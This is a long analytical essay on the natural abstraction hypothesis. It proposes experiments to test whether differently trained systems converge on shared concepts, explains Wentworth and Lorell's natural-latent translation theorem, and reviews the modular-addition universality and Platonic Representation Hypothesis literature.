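The concept "inner square" no longer helps B. A program that tried to paint the square black and the rim white would keep turning the same tiles back and forth. Both players can save moves by keeping track of four tiles instead of 36 pixels, even though their goals differ as much as before.

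Harwood suggested trying to prove that an agent can't pursue a goal better than chance unless the goal can be stated in natural abstractions. He thinks supporters of the hypothesis need a result like this, because an objective set of abstractions could exist without most minds using it. For example, general relativity may be the correct account of gravity, but an agent whose goals require only Newtonian mechanics has no reason to learn it.

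Wentworth has mentioned an extreme case, a goal that the world makes impossible to pursue. Someone interested only in the tenth binary digit of a gas molecule's later position can't predict it better than chance, so they have no use for any abstraction of the gas. Whether ordinary goals run into similar limits depends on whether the real world is more like the tiles or the original board, which is a question about abstractability.

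Harwood also offered to take any abstraction that commenters named and design a system that lacks it by changing one of the four conditions. They proposed the counting numbers, "underwater", "empty" and "full". He could use the players he already has for the counting numbers, since neither needs to count. But supporters expect narrow systems to lack most abstractions in the pool, so a refutation would need a general system that manages without numbers.

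Researchers can test for a common pool without waiting for a fully general system. They would train many systems with different goals in the same world, list the concepts each one uses, and keep a running total of the different concepts found. (This requires a rule for when two concepts are the same, which is a problem in itself.)

Suppose the pool contains 100 concepts and each system uses 30 of them, chosen at random. One system reveals 30 concepts, five reveal about 83, and ten reveal about 97. The total levels off because later systems mostly use concepts that earlier ones already revealed. If there were no common pool, ten systems could reveal 300 concepts and the total would still be rising.

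Overlap should also increase with generality. Two systems that each use 30 of the 100 concepts share nine on average, while two that each use 90 must share at least 80. If general systems overlapped no more than narrow ones, the defender's reply would fail.

### The cost of avoiding shared concepts

The defender claimed that reasoning which is both efficient and correct uses natural abstractions, not that modelling the world without them is impossible. A system could reason correctly but inefficiently without them, by simulating everything at the quantum level or learning from exponentially more data. It could also reason efficiently with an abstraction that doesn't match the world, but it would make wrong predictions.

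This reply works well for the first comparison in the pixel game, between the program with 72 rules and the program with four. On a board of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, the first program would need two million rules, while the second would still need only four. Even on the 6-by-6 board, a table listing a move for every possible board and cursor position would need about 2.5 trillion entries.

Players A and B both play perfectly using four rules each, but their concepts are unrelated. Limited resources explain why neither player uses a list of pixels, but they don't explain why the players' concepts should match. To explain this case, the defender has to return to the claim that both sets of concepts belong to the pool.

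Claims about how hard it is to avoid natural abstractions also need evidence. The number of rules, 72 here, grows in proportion to the number of pixels, whereas the defender expects the difficulty to grow exponentially. One reader of Wentworth's work has asked for a proof that only systems using his kind of abstraction can learn from a manageable number of examples. Without such a proof, researchers have to measure the difficulty.

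One way to try to refute the claim is to build a counterexample. A researcher trains a network to predict the behaviour of a simulated gas, and uses a simple probe to try to read the temperature from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. Training penalises the network whenever the probe succeeds. The researcher then enlarges the network until it predicts as well as a network trained without the penalty.

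If predicting accurately under the penalty takes a hundred times as much computation, that supports the reply that doing without an explicit concept of temperature takes far more computation. If 10% more is enough, a system can be accurate and efficient without the explicit concept. The penalty can't remove the information itself, because anything that predicts the pressure of a known amount of gas in a known volume has in effect worked out the temperature. The test measures how much extra computation a system needs when it doesn't store the temperature in a simple form.

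### Predicting the other player

Another commenter argued that Harwood had not decided what counts as nature. If nature is only the board, none of the four concepts in the game is natural, because they come from the players' goals. If nature includes the players, A makes the two halves natural, and B makes the rim and the square natural. The commenter then imagined both players on one board. A has to predict B's moves, so A should learn B's concepts if it is a good enough learner, and vice versa. The commenter called this a clean counterexample to Harwood's claim that converging systems need similar goals.

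Whether A needs B's concepts depends on the rules. The players want the same colour on 18 of the pixels and opposite colours on the other 18. With a million timesteps, A could ignore B, patrol the whole board and fix any pixel that is the wrong colour. If the game were so short that A could visit only half the board, A would do better by leaving the agreed pixels to B and concentrating on the disputed ones. To do that, A would have to know which pixels B wants black.

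In the short game, this reply also answers Harwood's point about bees. Wanting a high score gives A enough reason to understand B, even if A doesn't value that understanding for its own sake. But the reply works only for systems that affect one another. It also makes any concept natural once an influential player uses it, so a tester should count such concepts separately, as with gears priced by the phase of the moon.

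The commenter accepted that some concepts are not natural. The metre is not a natural concept in the way distance is, since other cultures have measured in yards and cubits. One subspecies of honeybee performs a round dance for food within about 10 metres of the hive and a waggle dance for food more than about 40 metres away. The distance at which these bees change dances may be of no use to any other animal. The concession is reasonable, but it means supporters have to say before an experiment which concepts they expect systems to share.

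### A continuous range of concepts

The defender thought the subset account predicted that even weak systems would draw their concepts from a discrete set, so researchers should not find agents using "a continuum of abstractions". This part of convergence is the easiest to test because it doesn't require a general system.

*Natural Abstraction*, a post about which abstractions suit most goals, describes a game in which an agent sees the state of the world and writes a message. The agent then chooses an action based only on the message, and its reward depends on the action and the state. The message is the agent's abstraction, so two agents with different goals share an abstraction if they prefer the same way of writing messages.

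Take a gear with rotation speed ω and temperature T, both Gaussian and scaled to have a variance of 1. The message is a single number M, a weighted sum of the two. The agent then has to guess both quantities. Its goal puts a weight p on squared errors in speed and 1 − p on squared errors in temperature. If r₁ is the correlation of M with speed and r₂ its correlation with temperature, the best message maximises

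p r₁² + (1 − p) r₂².

When speed and temperature are uncorrelated, r₁² + r₂² = 1. The expression is then linear in r₁², so its largest value is at one end of the range. The agent therefore tracks only speed if p is more than half and only temperature if p is less than half, even though the setup doesn't assume a discrete choice.

In a real gearbox, however, friction makes fast gears hotter. The table compares the uncorrelated case with one in which speed and temperature have a correlation of 0.5.

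| Weight on speed (p) | Best message if uncorrelated | Correlated case: match with speed (r₁) | Correlated case: match with temperature (r₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Temperature only | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| 40% | Temperature only | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 50% | All mixtures equally good | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 60% | Speed only | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 70% | Speed only | 0.98 | 0.68 |

In the correlated case, agents with slightly different goals track slightly different mixtures of the two quantities. If abstractions were discrete, this continuous range would not exist. A supporter can reply that an agent with room for two numbers would store both quantities instead of a mixture. This reply defends the claim for capable systems, but the defender also applied the claim to weak ones.

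Real learners may not behave like this simple model, so the result should be tested experimentally. A researcher could train 200 networks that must compress their information about a gear into one number, giving each network a different practical task, such as predicting when the gear will wear out or how much power it delivers. The tasks should not be hand-picked mixtures of speed and temperature, since those would force the networks to track mixtures.

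Each network's number can then be written as ω cos θ + T sin θ, plus whatever else it contains. If the angles θ were spread evenly, only about 11% of the networks would be within 5 degrees of pure speed or pure temperature. A share much larger than 11% would support discreteness. Tight clusters at other angles would too, though they would suggest that the natural concepts are not the ones in physics textbooks. An even spread would refute discreteness for systems of this kind.

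### Small changes in goals

Harwood also passed on a suggestion from "Alex", presumably Alex Altair, with whom he had discussed the hypothesis. Small changes to a system's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and a large change in its abstractions would require exponentially different goals. Systems could then have different concepts, and the word "natural" would still mean something. Harwood found the idea promising but pointed out that somebody would have to define similarity between goals and between sets of abstractions.

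Part of the suggestion is easy to prove in the message game. Suppose a change of goals alters no reward by more than ε. The old way of writing messages loses at most ε, and any alternative gains at most ε, so the old way is still within 2ε of the best. A system whose goals change slightly can therefore keep its concepts and lose little reward.

After a small change in its goals, a system may still do slightly better by switching to very different concepts. When the gear's temperature and speed are uncorrelated, moving the weight on speed from 49% to 51% changes the best message from one that describes only temperature to one that describes only speed. Such jumps are unavoidable when the options are discrete, because the system has no intermediate option. The suggestion can survive if a system has hundreds of concepts and a small change in its goals replaces only one or two of them.

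The pixel game counts against the exponential part. Changing the desired colour of 18 pixels, one at a time, turns A's goal into B's. Harwood accepts that a strange and complicated enough goal could always produce strange concepts, but "black in the middle, white round the edge" is hardly more complicated than "black on top, white below". A supporter would again have to say that the original board has too little structure. On the tiles, the same change of goal leaves both players tracking the same four things.

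### Too many similar abstractions

Charlie Steiner challenges discreteness in another way, objecting that human values may correspond to many natural abstractions or even to a continuum. In *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them*, he concludes that the structure of the world would then mostly, rather than almost entirely, determine the right concept. Engineers would have to choose their examples more carefully and would need higher standards for telling good results from bad ones. Erik Jenner and colleagues mention that Steiner has also raised the opposite worry, that AI systems may learn too few natural abstractions.

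Wentworth's scatter plot of six clumps is the best available answer to the objection that data may form a continuum, and it implies a test. As a researcher gradually changes a clustering method's settings, the groups should stay almost the same for long stretches and then suddenly merge. If points move steadily from one group to another throughout, the data have no natural clusters.

The analogy applies only where there are gaps between groups. If two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, the combined data have two peaks only when the centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Trees and fish are probably far enough apart by any reasonable measure. Steiner doubts that the same is true of the various things people call human values, and a scatter plot drawn with clumps in it can't settle the question.

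The analogy also doesn't answer the other half of Steiner's objection, because dividing the points into six groups or into two may be equally natural. Even without a continuum, a person could mean one of the six clumps while an AI system uses a group made up of three of them, so that two thirds of the system's group is something the person didn't mean.

*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* replies by ranking the candidates, weighting each learning algorithm's preference according to how efficiently it learns, in data, time and memory. (The post makes the weight inversely proportional to efficiency, which is presumably a mistake, because that would favour the least efficient learners.) This helps in testing convergence, because a tester can calculate a weighted average over a chosen list of learners but cannot count all possible minds. The reply would fail if efficient learners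 of different designs consistently ranked different candidates first.

### A version that could fail

To be refutable, the convergence claim has to specify which systems it covers. Wentworth's working answer is "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which includes evolved brains and neural networks trained in small steps but excludes handwritten programs. For these systems to converge on a structure, it must be more than useful, since a search by small steps won't find every useful structure, but it need not be indispensable, since a system outside the class might manage with something else.

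Example – A test that convergence could fail

Supporters and sceptics agree on a simulated world that contains fluids, solid objects and simple creatures, but no human data. They train 40 systems of at least five designs, improving each one in small steps.

All the systems share this world, and each has sensors or instruments from which the relevant quantities can be inferred. Their senses and goals differ, and their memory limits vary by up to a factor of ten.

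After training, the researcher draws 100 new tasks from a published list. A system counts as general if it achieves at least 90% of the best known score on 90 of them. It counts as efficient if it used no more than ten times as much computation and data as the general system that used the least. If fewer than 20 systems are both general and efficient, the test is inconclusive.

The researcher uses a method fixed in advance to extract the concepts of the remaining systems. Two systems overlap enough if at least 80% of each system's concepts have a match in the other. The same method must match fewer than 20% of decoy concepts taken from untrained networks.

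The claim of convergence fails if more than a quarter of the pairs overlap too little. The claim of discreteness fails if more than 10% of the extracted concepts are mixtures that lie between the others.

The resource limit is generous to supporters of the hypothesis. If avoiding the shared concepts takes exponentially more resources, any system that avoids them should need more than ten times the minimum. The overlap threshold also allows for some measurement error, because two systems that each use 90% of a common pool must share at least about 89% of their concepts.

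Harwood's two players would not take part in this test, since neither could do a new task. The pixel game therefore doesn't refute this version of the claim, but the version depends heavily on what "general" means. The defender wrote that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If a tester used that as the definition, every general system would share those abstractions by definition, and no experiment could count against convergence. The published tasks should therefore ask for physical results, such as moving an object to a certain place or keeping a creature alive, and never for a concept by name. Sceptics should also help write the list, because if every task required temperature, every successful system would be certain to track it.

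## When do two systems count as having the same abstraction?

Researchers can't test whether two systems have converged on the same concepts until they define when two concepts are the same. Different definitions can give opposite results for the same pair of systems.

Example – Four networks that predict pressure

Four neural networks make identical predictions of the pressure of a fixed amount of gas in a sealed box. Network A stores the temperature in Celsius and network B in Fahrenheit. Network C stores the typical speed of the molecules, which rises with the square root of the absolute temperature. Network D stores the position and velocity of every molecule and looks up the pressure in an enormous memorised table.

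| Definition of sameness | Networks that match A |
|---|---|
| Same behaviour: the systems give the same answers. | B, C and D |
| Same information: each system's stored value determines the other's. | B and C |
| Easy translation: a simple rule, here a straight-line formula, converts each value into the other. | B |
| Same mechanism: the systems carry out the same steps. | B, if a change of units doesn't count as a different step |

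Wentworth has ruled out defining sameness as same behaviour, because the hypothesis is about internal structure. Under that definition, any two systems that predict perfectly would count as having the same abstractions, so convergence would be nearly trivial. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, credit the philosopher W. V. Quine with popularising the point that matching predictions do not determine internal structure.

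The definition based on information requires the two systems to hold the same information, meaning that H(A | B) and H(B | A) are both zero. Here H(A | B) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about A's value once B's value is known.

Easy translation also limits how complicated the conversion may be. One strict version allows only rotations. Ziyin and Chuang explain a proof that two deep linear networks, a simplified kind of neural network, meet this requirement after standard training, even when their sizes and training data differ. Every pair of layers learns the same representation up to a rotation. Ziyin and Chuang also identify at least six ways this agreement can break down.

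### The one-way permutation

Two systems can hold exactly the same information even when translating from one to the other is infeasible. The clearest example is the one-way permutation from cryptography. A permutation rearranges a set of items without merging any of them, so it always has an inverse. A one-way permutation is easy to compute but infeasible to invert for almost every item.

In a standard candidate, x is a whole number from 1 to 10 and y is the remainder when 2^x is divided by 11.

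| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Each number from 1 to 10 appears once in the bottom row, so y determines x. Anyone can invert this small example by reading the table backwards. If a suitable prime number with 2,048 binary digits replaces 11, a computer still needs only about 3,000 multiplications to get from x to y, but no published method lets an ordinary computer get back in a reasonable time. (Nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist, and a large quantum computer could invert this one.)

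Suppose one system stores x and another stores y. They hold the same information, but translation is feasible only from x to y. Translation can be infeasible in both directions if one system stores the remainder of gˣ and the other stores the remainder of hˣ, where g and h are two bases and nobody knows which power of g gives h. Understanding one system perfectly would then not help an engineer read the other.

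This is a serious problem for the information-based definition, but it is probably rare in practice, for two reasons. First, most everyday concepts have few possible values. A temperature between 0 and 100 °C, measured to a tenth of a degree, has 1,001. An engineer could scramble every value, list the results, and use the list to reverse the scrambling. The problem arises only for concepts with too many values to list, such as the distribution of DNA sequences in a species of tree.

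The other reason is that a system has to use what it stores. With this permutation, telling from y whether x is in the upper or lower half of its range is about as hard as recovering x completely. If x were a temperature, a system that stored only y couldn't tell hot from cold, so training would be unlikely to produce such a system.

But a translation can be possible and still be complex, so a tester has to limit how complex the translator can be. If the limit allows only straight-line formulas, the translator will miss the match between networks A and C. If the limit is very loose, the translator can compute the concept itself. Given network D's list of velocities, it could calculate the temperature, and the tester would wrongly conclude that D has that concept. A tester can detect this by training the same translator on the raw data. If it does just as well, the match is not evidence that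 the network has the concept.

### Natural latents and the translation theorem

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell have worked out conditions under which one system's concept is guaranteed to be a function of another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two separate regions of a gas. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every possible observation of X₁ and X₂, but each explains the observations with their own latent variable, Λ.

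A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for somebody who knows the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each part determines the latent on its own, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions, mediation and redundancy. Either of two regions of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once an observer has that estimate, they can learn almost nothing about one region from the details of the other. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is redundant, because any small patch of the bicycle's frame shows it. But the colour may not mediate between the patches, since they could also share lighting.

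Real systems rarely meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share given the latent. The redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the uncertainty about the latent that remains when only one part is known.

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob share a predictive distribution for X₁ and X₂ and that both of their latents mediate. Under those assumptions, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. In the approximate case,

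H(Alice's latent | Bob's latent) ≤ Bob's mediation error + 2 × Alice's redundancy error.

The proof that naturalness is enough has four steps in the exact case:

1. By redundancy, Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
2. Bob makes the same predictions as Alice, so he is also certain that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal.
3. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
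4. Two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if they are constant. Each value of Bob's latent therefore allows only one value of Alice's.

The proof of the converse relies on the fact that Bob can choose any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. He could choose X₁, which trivially mediates between them, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. He could instead choose X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. These two requirements are the redundancy condition.

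If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they hold the same information. If only Alice's is natural, Bob's may hold far more information than hers. If Bob keeps every detail of X₁, he resembles network D, which contains the information about temperature but doesn't separate it from the rest.

Wentworth and Lorell give an intuitive argument that systems with limited room to pass information along should tend to represent a natural latent, because it is the smallest latent that mediates. The argument is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove its conclusion.

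The theorem also doesn't show that anyone can carry out the translation. Relabelling a latent's values preserves both conditions, so scrambling a natural latent with a one-way permutation produces another natural latent. Erik Jenner and colleagues had criticised Wentworth's earlier theorems for leaving out how a system encodes its abstractions, and Wentworth agreed.

Alice and Bob can partly get around this problem if Bob can use his latent to generate typical observations and Alice can work out her latent from an observation. Bob describes a region of gas that fits his latent, and Alice reads off its temperature. In the exact case, every region he could describe gives her the same answer. The translation is therefore infeasible only if Bob can't generate examples or Alice can't work out her latent from them. People do something similar when they explain a word by drawing a picture.

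### A biased coin

The size of the errors matters, and a coin makes them easy to calculate. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, meaning its probability of landing heads, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely at first. Somebody flips it 1,000 times. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so X₁ is the first 500 flips and X₂ the last 500. (Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for rolls of a die.)

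If the first half contains 310 heads and the second 298, the estimates of the coin's bias are 0.620 and 0.596. An estimate from 500 flips is typically off by about √(0.25/500), or 0.022, so a gap of 0.024 is unremarkable.

The exact bias mediates perfectly because the flips are independent given the bias. But it fails redundancy when the error is measured in bits, because no finite number of flips determines a number with unlimited decimal places. Rounding the bias reduces the redundancy error but increases the mediation error. The table gives approximate errors for two halves that share about 3.4 bits.

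| Latent | Mediation error | Redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| The exact bias | 0 bits | Infinite |
| The bias to the nearest 0.1 | 0.6 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Whether the bias is above 0.5 | 2.5 bits | 0.06 bits |

The rounded bias is only roughly natural. With more flips, the halves would share more information and a tester could round more finely, but the best compromise would still leave errors of about half a bit.

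Wentworth and Lorell calculate a case where the guarantee is tighter. They take two batches of 1,000 flips and ask which side of the coin came up more often in the first. Somebody who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about this and would guess wrong about 2% of the time. By the theorem, somebody who knows the coin's bias has an uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

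Average uncertainty, measured in bits, can be low even if translation between two agents' concepts fails completely in rare cases. Suppose each agent has a version of a 10-bit concept, and the versions agree in 99.5% of situations and are unrelated in the other 0.5%. The average uncertainty about one version given the other is less than 0.1 bits. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" by this average, and leaves open whether any other sense of the phrase follows from it.

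### Later results

The redundancy condition in the 2025 paper applies to deterministic natural latents. The earlier, stochastic version requires only that one part add almost no information about the latent for someone who has seen the other. The coin's exact bias comes much closer to meeting this condition, since the second 500 flips add only about half a bit of information about it.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, a post from August 2025, claimed to prove that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. The post introducing *Natural Latents* relied on this result to argue that the paper lost no generality by using the deterministic version. Alfred Harwood and a colleague then found that one step of the proof neglected a term that does not vanish. Wentworth and Lorell couldn't repair the proof,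 but they announced a new one about a year later.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies a more serious limitation. The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but natural latents can change completely when two agents' predictions differ slightly.

Example – Two sheets of random digits

A machine prints two sheets, each with a million random binary digits. Alice is almost certain that the second sheet is a copy of the first, and Bob is almost certain that the sheets are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰.

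Alice's natural latent is the full list of a million digits, and Bob's is empty because he sees nothing for a latent to explain. But about 50 bits of evidence, a tiny amount compared with the million digits on each sheet, would be enough for either of them to give the other even odds of being right.

A commenter asked whether this behaviour is undesirable, since one decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up a system. That is a good defence of natural latents as a description of learning, but it is less help to an engineer who wants a person's concept and a machine's concept to match before the decisive evidence arrives.

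One possible repair is to define natural latents using the environment's true distribution rather than each agent's predictions. Another is to look for latents that survive changes in the agents' beliefs. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, if a latent stays natural over a mixture of distributions as the weights change, it is approximately natural over each of those distributions. In the example, neither Alice's latent nor Bob's would qualify.

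### What could refute the theorem, and what could refute its use

The translation theorem states what follows from its assumptions, so no observation could refute it. Only a mistake in the proof could undermine it, and readers would find that by checking the steps, as Harwood and his colleague did with the August 2025 proof.

We could refute the claim that the theorem applies to people and machines by finding that most human concepts fall far short of the theorem's conditions.

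Example – Testing whether human concepts are natural latents

A researcher draws 300 everyday concepts at random and chooses two parts of the world for each before collecting any data. For a tree's species, the parts could be photographs of a leaf and of the bark.

A concept passes if it accounts for at least 80% of the information the two parts share, and each part alone removes at least 80% of the uncertainty about the concept. If only 60 of the 300 concepts pass, most human concepts are not natural latents over the chosen parts.

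The tree's species could fail this test, because the tree's age and health also affect both the leaf and the bark. A supporter could reasonably reply that the natural latent is the combination of species, age and health, and that the species name refers to one component of it. But then the concept itself is not a natural latent, and the theorem doesn't explain why people would divide the combination that way.

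A supporter could also choose different parts of the world. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts. But if the supporter may search for suitable parts after seeing the results, no concept can fail.

The theorem would also be of little use if capable agents made different predictions. Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, so two physicists who disagree about black holes can still share a concept of temperature. But a powerful AI system may predict many things much better than people can. If a person gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance and the system gives it 95%, they don't share a predictive distribution for the weather, so the theorem guarantees nothing about their concepts of it. The theorem covers less the more such predictions differ, which a researcher could measure by comparing the two sets of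 probabilities across the subjects people care about.

### The dispute over modular addition

Experimenters have argued about whether networks that learn modular addition use the same mechanism. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to return the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number n. On a clock, where n = 12, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Many of the experiments use n = 59.

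The 2023 results seemed to count against strong forms of convergence. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied networks trained on modular addition and on rearrangements of objects. They concluded that every network used the same general method. It turns each input into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with each possible answer.

The networks still differed in which families of matrices they used and how many. Chughtai and colleagues therefore called this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share principles, and against strong universality, meaning that every network has the same features and circuits.

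Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a deeper difference in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Their networks placed the numbers around a circle, as on a clock face, but appeared to combine them in two different ways.

Example – Adding 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock

The Clock algorithm adds the angles. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is 1.

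The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint of the two numbers, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. The midpoints of all pairs with the answer 1 lie on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

The Pizza algorithm fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction.

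Zhong and colleagues therefore expected a Pizza network's confidence to depend on how far apart the two inputs are. On a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean strong dependence, one network scored 0.17 and another 0.85. The two had almost the same design, but only the higher-scoring one could learn how much attention to give each input. The researchers concluded that small changes in design can lead networks to learn different algorithms.

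Two teams that studied the same kind of network disagreed about its mechanism. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up that Chughtai and colleagues had used for rearrangements, but found no matrix multiplication. In their account, the neurons sort the rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 in first place. With five objects and five places, there are 25 such sets, and knowing which of them a rearrangement belongs to is enough to identify it. "Same mechanism" is therefore a hard standard to apply, because researchers compare explanations of networks, and they may explain the same network in different ways.

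### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the differences were in the details of a single algorithm. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

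The networks use a less exact method, in which each group of neurons responds to the inputs in waves of a certain frequency and gives high scores to the correct answer and some wrong ones. Different frequencies favour different wrong answers, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. The table shows idealised scores for n = 59, using the frequencies 17, 3 and 44 that Zhong and colleagues found in one of their networks.

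| Possible answer | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Correct answer + 7 | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.6 |
| Correct answer + 20 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.9 |

McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, including both of Zhong's designs. Simple waves closely fitted the neurons in the first layer, and in many training conditions, replacing neurons with the fitted waves did not reduce accuracy. In most designs, the number of frequencies grew only logarithmically with n, as their theory predicted. They compare the remaining differences to those between two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures.

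This is good evidence of a shared pattern, but the team's central term is very broad. They say neurons respond to "approximate cosets", sets of numbers a fixed step apart, but their definition hardly limits the size of these sets. A simple wave is positive for about half of all possible numbers, and that half counts as an approximate coset. The team acknowledge that any such wave satisfies their theorem. The fitted waves and the logarithmic growth are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem.

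In a follow-up, many of the same researchers trained 703 networks of four designs and compared the shapes of their representations (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*). In the first layer, the supposed Clock and Pizza networks both arranged the pairs of inputs in a disc, as the Pizza algorithm does. So did one of Zhong's own Clock networks. This undermines the 2023 claim that the two designs learn different circuits.

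But the fourth design, which keeps the two inputs separate at the start, produced a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. The torus records the positions of a and b in four numbers, while the disc records only the two sums of their coordinates and so doesn't show which input was which.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still count this as universality, because a linear projection turns the torus into the disc. They suggest that networks may in general learn either a universal shape or a linear projection of it. Testing this requires a limit on how much the projection may discard, because a projection can discard almost everything. The torus can also be translated into the disc but not the disc into the torus, so the two don't hold the same information.

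### Fixing the level of description

The verdict on these networks depends on the level at which a researcher describes them.

| What the researcher compares | Clock and Pizza designs | The design that keeps inputs separate, against the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Same | Same |
| Frequencies | Vary between training runs | Vary between training runs |
| Shape of the first-layer representation | Same | Different |
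| Overall algorithm, as McCracken and colleagues describe it | Same | Same |

Whether two networks count as having the same abstraction can depend on which translations between them are allowed. Suppose one network arranges the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle at frequency 17, and another does so at frequency 3. Each circle gives every number its own position, so the two hold the same information, and a table with 59 entries translates between them. But waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated, so if only linear formulas are allowed, the circles don't match at all.

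McCracken and colleagues argue that much of the confusion comes from comparing networks without distinguishing levels of description, and that the field has no clear definition of which structures should be universal. They are right, so a researcher has to choose the level before the test. Two networks almost never have the same weights, so convergence almost always fails at the lowest level. It always succeeds at the highest level, where every successful network computes a + b and takes the remainder. A supporter or sceptic who changed the level after seeing the results could therefore get the answer they wanted.

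A useful level is one at which a network could succeed at the task and still not match. The algorithm that McCracken and colleagues describe passes this check, because a network could instead memorise every sum, or add the numbers normally and subtract 59 when the total is too large. Zhong and colleagues reported networks that arranged the numbers along lines and more complicated curves instead of circles. These networks would be a good place to look for exceptions.

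The natural abstraction hypothesis claims that systems converge on the summaries they learn and use, which narrows the choice of level at which to compare them. Two networks that calculate the same temperature by different steps would therefore not refute it. Modular addition is a weak test of the claim because every network that solves the task must compute the same final summary, the remainder. The frequencies that networks use to compute the remainder are a better test because the task does not determine them, and they vary from one training run to the next.

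## Why do supporters and sceptics read the same experiments differently?

Researchers can analyse a small network that does modular addition and debate its circuits. They can't yet do this fully for large image and text models, so they usually compare those models by representational similarity, a score of how similarly two systems represent the same inputs. The best-known scores come from a 2024 paper. Two other teams re-analysed the same kind of data in 2026, and supporters and sceptics can each find support in all three papers.

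### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should recover the world that produced them.

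A vision model turns a photograph into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and a language model turns the caption into another. Nobody can compare the two lists entry by entry, because the entries have different meanings and the lists may differ in length. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model places close together. Their main measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, takes each of n items, finds its k nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

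score = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If a photograph of a lighthouse has ten nearest neighbours in the vision model, and two of their captions are among the ten nearest to the lighthouse's caption in the language model, that item scores 0.2.

Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more of a standard set of tasks arranged images more similarly. A second comparison, between vision models and language models, used captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of images. More detailed captions also increased the resemblance, which suggests that some of the remaining difference comes from what captions leave out.

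The highest alignment score was about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this indicates strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with major differences.

They also proved convergence for an idealised world, in which each event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. A common method, contrastive learning, trains a model to judge whether two observations a and b occurred close together. Apart from a constant, the best such model gives them a similarity of

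log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would produce. If lightning and rain occur together eight times as often as chance, the similarity is log₂ 8 = 3. It is 3 for pictures and 3 for words, because both appear exactly when the events do. Real observations lose information, so the proof doesn't cover them. No photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example the team credit to a reviewer.

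### What unrelated models would score

Whether 0.16 is high depends partly on what two unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) works out this baseline for several measures.

For nearest neighbours the calculation is short. Model A picks k of the n − 1 other items as neighbours of a given item. If model B is unrelated, each of its k picks has a probability of k/(n − 1) of being among A's. The expected number in common is k × k/(n − 1), and dividing by k gives

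chance score = k/(n − 1).

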